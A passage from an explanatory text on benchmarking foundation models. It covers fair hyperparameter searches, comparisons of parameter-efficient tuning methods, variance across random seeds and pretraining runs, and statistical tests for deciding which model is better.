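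Swin-Tiny and SwinV2-Tiny have similar designs, so the large gaps between their scores look more like failed training runs than a weakness of transformers. The two often failed on different datasets. Swin-Tiny reached 78.2% on a dataset of bird species and SwinV2-Tiny only 66.9%, but on chest X-rays SwinV2-Tiny reached 86.4% and Swin-Tiny 70.4%. With about 1,000 plant images, SwinV2-Tiny got 21.5%, Swin-Tiny 48.6% and ConvNeXt-Tiny 64.7%. The recipe's learning rate, 0.001, was 100 times the rate that Kerssies and colleagues used for their transformer backbones. In Battle of the Backbones, SwinV2-Tiny came second among the small models.

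Jeevan and Sethi also reported the best of three runs, measured on the test set, which favours models whose results vary a lot. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This adds 1.7 points for a model with a standard deviation of 2 points, but less than 0.2 points for one with a standard deviation of 0.2 (own calculation).

Their results are still useful to someone who plans to use the same recipe and has no time to adjust it. They show which combinations of model and recipe work, but they are weak evidence about what each model could achieve.

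Linear probing has fewer settings to tune, but they can still affect the ranking. Lehmann and colleagues varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights of the linear layer small. The best value for one model was about 400 times the best value for another (own calculation). Using a popular software package's default value for every model lowered scores by 1.6 points on average and by 7.8 points in the worst case. The top five of their 100 models were within 1.2 points of each other, so a fixed setting could easily have changed which one came first.

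The alternative is to search for good settings for each model separately, but this is fair only if every model gets a similar search. A common mistake is to tune a new model carefully and run its rivals with default settings. Suppose that models A and B are equally good, and that on any task each model's scores across settings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers try 20 settings for A and report the best result, but run B once, with a default that is no better or worse than a typical setting.

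All 21 scores come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. A's best result therefore has a 20/21 (95%) chance of beating B's single result. A's expected score is 81.9 and B's is 80.0. The table shows what happens if the researchers try more settings for B (own calculations).

| Settings tried for A | Settings tried for B | Chance that A's best is higher | A's expected lead (points) |
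|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 95% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 80% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 50% | 0 |

Over 19 independent tasks, A would win about 18, and a sign test would give a p-value below 0.0001. Adding tasks would only make the false result look more certain. Even if B were one point better than A at every setting, A would still lead by 0.9 points on average.

The reason the settings gave different results determines how misleading A's score of 81.9 is. If some settings are really better than others, A can achieve that score in practice, but B could achieve it too after a similar search. If the differences are only luck on the test set, A's advantage will disappear on new data. Choosing the setting on validation data and measuring the result once on the test set keeps this luck from inflating A's score, but the comparison is still unfair unless B gets an equal search.

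GEO-Bench-2 lets researchers try at most 16 settings per dataset for each model, and they must choose among them using the validation data. They then train the model five more times with the chosen setting and report the test results. Each set of options should cover at least four datasets, so researchers can't design a special search for each one. The drawback is that the full procedure needs about 5,600 training runs for the 14 models and 19 datasets in the original study (own calculation), while one fixed recipe with three seeds would need about 800.

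Giving every model the same number of trials also doesn't treat them perfectly equally. Sixteen runs of a large model take much more compute than 16 runs of a small one, and a range of learning rates that suits one model may miss the best value for another. Choosing settings on validation data can also go wrong when the validation set is small. In Cryo-Bench, the sea-ice task had only 51 validation scenes, and the setting chosen on them was also the best on the test set for just 40% of the models. U-Net, one of the networks trained from scratch, dropped from 27.2 to 18.5 on that task because of a poorly chosen setting.

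The choice of rate for U-Net affects the study's main comparison. Kaushik and colleagues report that four of the 13 foundation models beat U-Net after the search, but they used U-Net's average at the common rate, 69.3. With rates chosen on validation data, as for the other models, U-Net averages 67.7 and seven foundation models beat it (own calculation). Using the common rate keeps one unlucky choice from lowering U-Net's average, but it means that U-Net is tuned by a different rule from the other models. A paper should at least state which rule it used for each model.

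### Fourteen tuning methods, searched with equal care

Equal searches can also change conclusions about tuning methods themselves. Parameter-efficient tuning trains only a small number of weights, which are either existing weights in the backbone or new ones added to it. The best-known method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Instead of changing a large weight matrix $W$ with $D \times D$ entries, LoRA keeps it frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

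$$W' = W + AB$$

$A$ has $D$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $D$ columns. With $D = 768$, as in ViT-B, and $r = 8$, LoRA trains 12,288 parameters instead of 589,824, or about 2% as many (own calculation).

*Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares 14 parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods on VTAB-1k, a version of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) designed the original benchmark to test how well models adapt to varied new tasks from few examples, and described it in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*. VTAB-1k has 19 classification tasks with 1,000 training images each. Seven use ordinary photographs, four use specialised images such as medical scans and satellite pictures, and eight test scene understanding,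 such as counting objects or judging distances.

Mai and colleagues used the same backbone throughout, a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k. For each method and task, they trained on 800 of the 1,000 images and used the other 200 to choose the learning rate, other training settings and the number of added weights. They then trained on all 1,000 and measured accuracy on the original test set. The table shows some of the results. The average gives equal weight to the three groups of tasks, so each specialised task counts twice as much as each scene task.

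| Method | What it trains besides the output layer | Weights trained (millions) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Nothing | 0 | 61.9 |
| Full-model tuning | The whole backbone | 85.8 | 70.0 |
| VPT-Shallow | Extra inputs to the first layer | 0.07 | 67.3 |
| VPT-Deep | Extra inputs to every layer | 0.43 | 75.6 |
| BitFit | The constants (biases) in each layer | 0.10 | 75.6 |
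| LoRA | Thin matrices added to the weights | 0.55 | 76.5 |
| Houlsby adapter | Two small networks in each layer | 0.77 | 77.2 |
| Convpass | Small convolutional networks in each layer | 0.49 | 77.6 |

Apart from VPT-Shallow, all the parameter-efficient methods scored between 74.7% and 77.6%. Earlier papers had reported much worse results for simple methods such as BitFit, and Mai and colleagues attribute this to poor implementations and settings. An especially important setting, randomly skipping parts of the network during training, helped every method, but researchers usually leave it off.

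The larger gap is between these parameter-efficient methods and the two standard strategies, full-model tuning and linear probing. LoRA beat full-model tuning on 18 of the 19 tasks, and linear probing beat it on 8 (own counts). Training all 86 million weights on 1,000 images can easily make the model overfit, learning details of those images that don't carry over to new ones. More data narrows the gap. When Mai and colleagues used the full training sets of three datasets, full-model tuning caught up on two, but the parameter-efficient methods stayed ahead on CIFAR-100, a set of ordinary photographs.

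Other studies also suggest that full-model tuning doesn't always get the best performance from a model. In *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2025), LoRA was more accurate than full-model tuning for five of six models on a dataset of textures. Lehmann and colleagues found that model rankings under LoRA were also closer to those from frozen tests, with a $\tau$ of 0.82 compared with 0.69 for full-model tuning. A frozen benchmark is therefore a somewhat safer guide for someone who plans to use LoRA than for someone who plans to tune the full model.

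Methods with similar accuracy can still make different errors. In the study by Mai and colleagues, most pairs of methods gave different answers for about 20% of the images of textures and eye scans, and for about 35% in DMLab, a task with scenes from a 3D game. But the methods still share many of their errors. If two methods were each right on 70% of the texture images and their errors were unrelated, they would differ on at least 42% of those images (own calculation).

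Mai and colleagues also let the methods vote on each image. On most datasets, the majority vote was more accurate than the worst single method, but this doesn't show that voting beats the best one. Some of the disagreement between methods also comes from the random seed, because two runs of the same method with different seeds would give different answers for some images.

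## Random seeds and repeated runs

Changing the random seed changes a model's score, even when the settings and data stay the same. A model's lead on a task may therefore be no larger than the difference between two of its own runs. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured how large that difference can be for vision models.

### Ten thousand seeds

Picard trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Each run took 30 seconds, short enough to try 10,000 seeds. Picard also did another 500 runs of a minute each to check whether longer training would remove the differences between seeds. Accuracy stopped rising after about 25 passes through the data, and the spread stayed the same from then on.

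For the much larger ImageNet, Picard tuned three pretrained backbones with 50 seeds each, because training from scratch would have taken too much compute. The seed therefore affected only the new output layer and the order of the images.

| Training | Seeds | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 30 seconds | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |
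| CIFAR-10, 1 minute | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, supervised ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, DINO ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.15 | 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 |
| ImageNet, DINO vision transformer | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

Most seeds give results close to the mean, but the best and worst of the 10,000 seeds differ by 1.82 points. On ImageNet the gap is only about 0.4 points, though Picard notes that computer vision researchers widely consider an improvement of about half a point there significant.

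The expected gain from picking the best seed grows with the number of seeds tried. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 runs is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 50 is 2.2 above, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above. For the supervised ResNet-50, the best of 50 should therefore gain about 0.2 points, which matches the observed gain (own calculations). Researchers can also find a lucky seed unintentionally because, as Picard points out, those who keep adjusting a model until its score improves are also trying new random choices each time.

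### Lucky seeds on new data

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found this mostly untrue for standard training. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and scored each one separately on two halves of the test set. The quarter that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

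The reason is that different runs make different mistakes on borderline images. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. If a run's errors on different images are unrelated, the variance of the test error between runs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of test images. For fully trained networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Only the small excess reflects real differences in quality. The estimated standard deviation of accuracy on unlimited new data is about 0.03 points, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

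*ResNet strikes back* (2021) gives similar evidence from 100 ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.10 points, the same as in Picard's runs from shared pretrained weights. The seed that scored best on the usual test images did not score best on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set. The seed used for the paper's main results was 0.13 points above average on the usual images and 0.09 points below average on ImageNet-V2.

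One of two important exceptions is unstable tuning. Jordan tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated standard deviation of only 0.21 on new data. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its runs really were much worse than others. Someone using the larger model would benefit from tuning it several times and keeping the run that does best on validation data.

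The other exception is test data that differs from the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.26 points on sketches of the same objects, more than seven times as high as on ordinary test images.

The variation between seeds probably also depends on the size of the task's dataset. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports results from five tuning seeds on standard language tasks. The standard deviation was about 4.3 points on RTE, which has only about 2,500 examples, and about 0.3 points on QQP, a much larger dataset (own calculation from the published variances). A fixed rule of ignoring gaps below one point would be too lenient for RTE and too strict for QQP.

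### Sources of variation besides the seed

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, separated the sources of variation in five tasks: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to immune molecules. They varied one source at a time, 200 times each, and kept the rest fixed. The sources were:

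- the sample of data used for training and testing
- the initial weights
- the order of the training data
- random changes to the training examples, such as cropping images
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training

They also repeated the search for good settings 20 times with each of three search methods.

The data sample was the largest source of variance. The initial weights, which researchers vary most often, usually caused less than half as much. The data order and the search for settings each caused about as much variance as the initial weights. The separate variances don't add up to the total, because the sources interact.

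*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the loss of a language model with 300 million parameters varied between runs. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources of variation were independent, varying both would give 0.0105 (own calculation). Each measured figure comes from just five runs, but earlier studies also found that any small change to a run can be enough to produce most of the variation.

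### Why it helps to vary everything

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible at once. Single scores may vary more as a result, but their average is more reliable. If every run uses the same split into training and test data, averaging cannot remove the effect of that particular split.

The formula for related tasks in GIFT-Eval also applies to runs that share some of their random choices. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, even 100 runs are only about as informative as two fully independent ones (own calculation). In the experiments, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights were, on the task where this helped most, about as informative as two runs that varied everything, including the search for settings. When everything except the settings varied, 100 runs were as informative as 2 to 100 fully independent ones, depending on the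 task. These runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when the search was repeated every time.

Most benchmarks of foundation models use one fixed data split so that they test every model on the same data. A better design would use several splits and test every model on each one.

### The probability that one model outperforms another

A pairwise win rate counts the tasks on which one model beats another. Bouthillier and colleagues propose a similar measure for repeated runs on a single task, the probability of outperforming, which is the chance that a run of model A scores higher than a run of model B. With $k$ pairs of runs, the estimate is the share of pairs that A wins.

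Suppose A is truly 1 point better than B, and each model's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} = 2.83$. The chance that it is positive is

$$P(A>B) = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{2.83}\right) = \Phi(0.354) = 0.64$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Averaging over $n$ runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so the chance that A has the higher average is $\Phi(\sqrt{n}/2.83)$.

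| Runs per model | Chance that the better model has the higher average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 22 | 95% |

Comparing single runs picks the wrong model more than a third of the time, and comparing five runs of each model still does so about one time in five. Testing on many tasks can partly make up for this. If A had the same 1-point advantage on each of 21 tasks, with one run per task, it would win about 13 on average and a majority about 91% of the time (own calculation). But nobody could tell from those results which of B's eight or so wins were luck.

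Using the same data split for both models also makes it more likely that the better one scores higher. If half of each model's variance comes from the split and affects both models equally, that chance rises from 64% to 69% with one run and from 79% to 87% with five (own calculation). Using the same seed for the initial weights helps little if the two models have different architectures.

To call A better, Bouthillier and colleagues require a bootstrap interval for the probability of outperforming that lies entirely above 50% and reaches above 75%. They chose 75% because it separated random variation from the size of typical published improvements in their five tasks. For a true probability of $\gamma$, with a 5% chance of each kind of error, the number of runs per model is

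$$N \geq \left(\frac{1.645+1.645}{\sqrt{6}\,(\gamma-0.5)}\right)^2$$

This gives 29 runs for a probability of 75%. The 1-point gap in the example has a probability of 64% and would need about 95 runs. The gap is also too small to matter by this standard, because a probability of 75% corresponds to a gap of 1.9 points (own calculations).

In simulations with 50 runs per model, the test wrongly detected a difference about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful differences. Requiring an average lead of two standard deviations, roughly the size of a typical published improvement, missed about 90%. With single runs, the same requirement missed about 75% and wrongly detected a difference about 10% of the time.

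The 75% condition is weaker than it looks because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed it. Winning 20 of 29 pairs would be enough, with an interval from about 52% to 86% (own calculation). A model that wins barely more than half of its runs could produce this result.

### Repeated runs in the score: GEO-Bench

Some benchmarks require repeated runs. Lacoste, Kerner and colleagues (2023), in *GEO-Bench*, introduced six classification and six segmentation tasks on satellite and aerial images, such as finding brick kilns or mapping cashew plantations. As in its successor, GEO-Bench-2, researchers can try up to 16 settings per task. They then train the model again with ten seeds. The scoring has three steps:

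1. Rescale each task's scores so that the worst of a fixed set of reference models gets 0 and the best gets 1. A new model can score above 1.
2. Pool a model's results over all tasks and seeds, drop the highest and lowest quarter, and average the rest. This is the interquartile mean.
3. Redraw the ten seeds within each task, with replacement, and repeat the calculation 1,000 times to get an interval.

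Because the reference scores are fixed, adding a model cannot change the scale, as it could in *Battle of the Backbones*. The interquartile mean also stops a few failed runs from dominating the score, but it can hide a consistent weakness. Suppose two models are run with ten seeds per task, and every seed gives the same result. Model A scores 0.8 on five tasks and 0 on a sixth, while model B scores 0.75 on all six. A has the lower mean, 0.67 against 0.75. But the interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of A's 60 results, which includes all ten zeros, so A scores 0.8 and ranks first (own calculation).

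The intervals in GEO-Bench estimate how much results would vary with new seeds on the same tasks, so a short interval doesn't mean that a model would keep its lead on other satellite data. The bootstrap in fev-bench instead resamples the tasks but not the runs. Lacoste and colleagues also saw noise in GEO-Bench from the choice of settings, which their ten seeds could not measure because all ten runs used the same settings.

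GEO-Bench recommends at least ten seeds because three to five are too few for reliable intervals. The usual 95% interval for a mean extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten (own calculation). GEO-Bench-2 calls for only five runs and 100 bootstrap rounds, probably because it has more datasets and larger models. With so few runs, the bootstrap also understates the standard error. For a plain mean, the shortfall is about 11% with five runs and 5% with ten (own calculation).

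Repeated runs also can't correct for an unbalanced choice of tasks. Simumba and colleagues rank Clay, a model pretrained on satellite images, first of 14 on their 12 core datasets but ninth on classification. Clay is strongest on tasks that require a prediction for every pixel. Eight of the core datasets are of this kind, and two are classification tasks.

### Repeating the pretraining itself

In the repeated runs described so far, researchers either trained ordinary networks or tuned models from fixed pretrained weights. To compare ways of building a foundation model, they have to repeat the pretraining. Kataria and colleagues repeated it to test whether the Transformer, the architecture of most models in their pulse-signal benchmark, suits these signals.

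A Transformer passes information between the patches of a signal through a layer called self-attention. Kataria and colleagues took the 85-million-parameter GPT-PPG design and replaced this layer with seven alternatives: three kinds of convolution, three recurrent layers (which pass information along the signal step by step) and a state-space layer (which works similarly). They also tried ALiBi, a form of attention that encodes patch positions differently. They pretrained all nine versions, including the original, to fill in hidden parts of the signal, using 104.8 million pulse segments and three seeds per version.

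They then froze the backbones, trained linear heads on 51 tasks, and analysed the 16 tasks on which at least one version learned something useful. The composite score in the table is the average standardised error over these 16 tasks, so lower is better. Its uncertainty is the standard deviation over seeds.

| Layer | Tasks better than the Transformer, of 16 | Median improvement | Composite score |
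|---|---|---|---|
| Local convolution | 14 | 6.3% | −0.43 ± 0.14 |
| Linear recurrent unit | 13 | 4.2% | −0.42 ± 0.11 |
| State-space | 13 | 5.7% | −0.41 ± 0.10 |
| Hyena (convolution) | 12 | 5.5% | −0.37 ± 0.03 |
| Global convolution | 14 | 9.0% | −0.33 ± 0.15 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 11 | 3.5% | 0.04 ± 0.24 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 10 | 0.8% | 0.32 ± 0.12 |
| ALiBi attention | 9 | 0.6% | 0.68 ± 0.04 |
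| Transformer | – | – | 0.91 ± 0.10 |

Each of the seven alternatives beat the Transformer on 10 to 14 of the 16 tasks, and the two attention versions had the two worst composite scores with every seed. The order of the top five is much less certain, since their scores differ by no more than the variation between seeds. Global convolution has the largest median improvement but the fifth-best composite score.

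There are 36 ways to choose two versions out of nine. Kataria and colleagues calculate that if the choice of layer made no difference, the chance of the two attention versions coming last with all three seeds would be $(1/36)^3$, or about 2 in 100,000. This is strong evidence that the layers differ, but weaker evidence that attention is the cause. If the nine versions differed consistently for unrelated reasons, the same two would come last every time, and the chance that these happened to be the attention versions would be 1 in 36, or about 3%, regardless of the number of seeds.

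A second experiment with different pulse data gives better evidence about attention. Kataria and colleagues again pretrained the Transformer and the three alternatives with the best composite scores, with three new runs for each combination of layer and objective. The alternatives beat the Transformer on 11 to 14 tasks when the objective was to fill in hidden patches, and on 13 or 14 when it was to predict the next patch. With a contrastive objective, which teaches the model to give similar features to two windows from the same recording, they won on only 6, 8 and 13 tasks. The suggested explanation is that attention can fill in a missing heartbeat by copying a neighbouring one, without learning much about the signal. Computing limits kept the second experiment to three alternatives and a fifth of the training steps.

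The same limits affected a comparison of pulse pretraining from random weights and from a general time-series model. After 2,000 steps, the median gain from starting with MOMENT was 4.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three pairs of runs. The gain from starting with Chronos-2 was 7.9%, but that came from a single pair, so the larger gain might be due to a better starting model or a lucky seed.

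### Pretraining seeds and tuning seeds

A tuning seed affects one task at a time, so its luck tends to average out over a benchmark. A pretraining seed affects the backbone, and therefore every task at once. Suppose a study uses $K$ pretraining runs and tunes each one $m$ times on a task. If $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_T$ are the standard deviations due to pretraining and tuning, the variance of the average score is

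$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{Km}$$

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between pretraining runs and 1 point between tuning runs of the same backbone. Tuning one backbone ten times then gives an average with a standard deviation of 1.05 points. The standard error calculated from those ten scores would be only about 0.32, because they share a backbone and so don't reflect variation between pretraining runs. Tuning ten separately pretrained backbones once each lowers the standard deviation of the average to 0.45 (own calculations).

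Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show how much variation the pretraining seed can cause. They pretrained a small Transformer with 278 seeds on artificial statements about city positions, such as the distance between two cities. They then tuned each model to calculate angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on angles that mix cities from the two groups. The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed angles ranged from 7% to 50%.

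They also tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. Tuning seeds mattered much less than pretraining seeds, except for models near the boundary between success and failure. Neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on the familiar kind of angle reliably predicted which models would succeed. This is an extreme case, with a tiny model, an artificial task and a test on shifted data. Jordan also found larger differences between seeds on shifted data than on ordinary test data.

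Results for larger language models are mixed. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) pretrained models of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds per size. Most runs developed very similarly, but a few were outliers. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the data order was the same.

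A study can measure variation from both pretraining and tuning, but it has to separate the two. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) does this for DNA models by tuning one pretrained model with three seeds, then tuning the models from three pretraining runs once each. The spread across the three pretraining runs also includes tuning variation, so only the excess over the spread between tuning seeds reflects pretraining.

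Such studies are rare mainly because of their cost. A developer who can afford ten pretraining runs will usually prefer one model trained with ten times the compute, and has little reason to release several equally good versions. Papers on pretraining methods often rely on small checks instead. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports single runs because of cost, but repeats the last 10% of one run with three different sets of data. The average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. This probably understates the variation between complete runs, since the three versions shared the first 90% of their training.

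*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three complete runs of both the standard method and a new one. The standard method's average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the new method improved on them by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a test of grammar, however, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a single run could have supported the conclusion that the new method hurts grammar or that it helps.

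Showing that one pretraining method or architecture is better than another requires several pretraining runs of each. Choosing between two released models does not, because the user will run those exact weights, and only the variation from tuning and test data is relevant. Bouthillier and colleagues make the same distinction between comparing training procedures and comparing finished models. The random-weights study of time-series models, for instance, had only one set of pretrained weights per model, so its results apply to those released weights.
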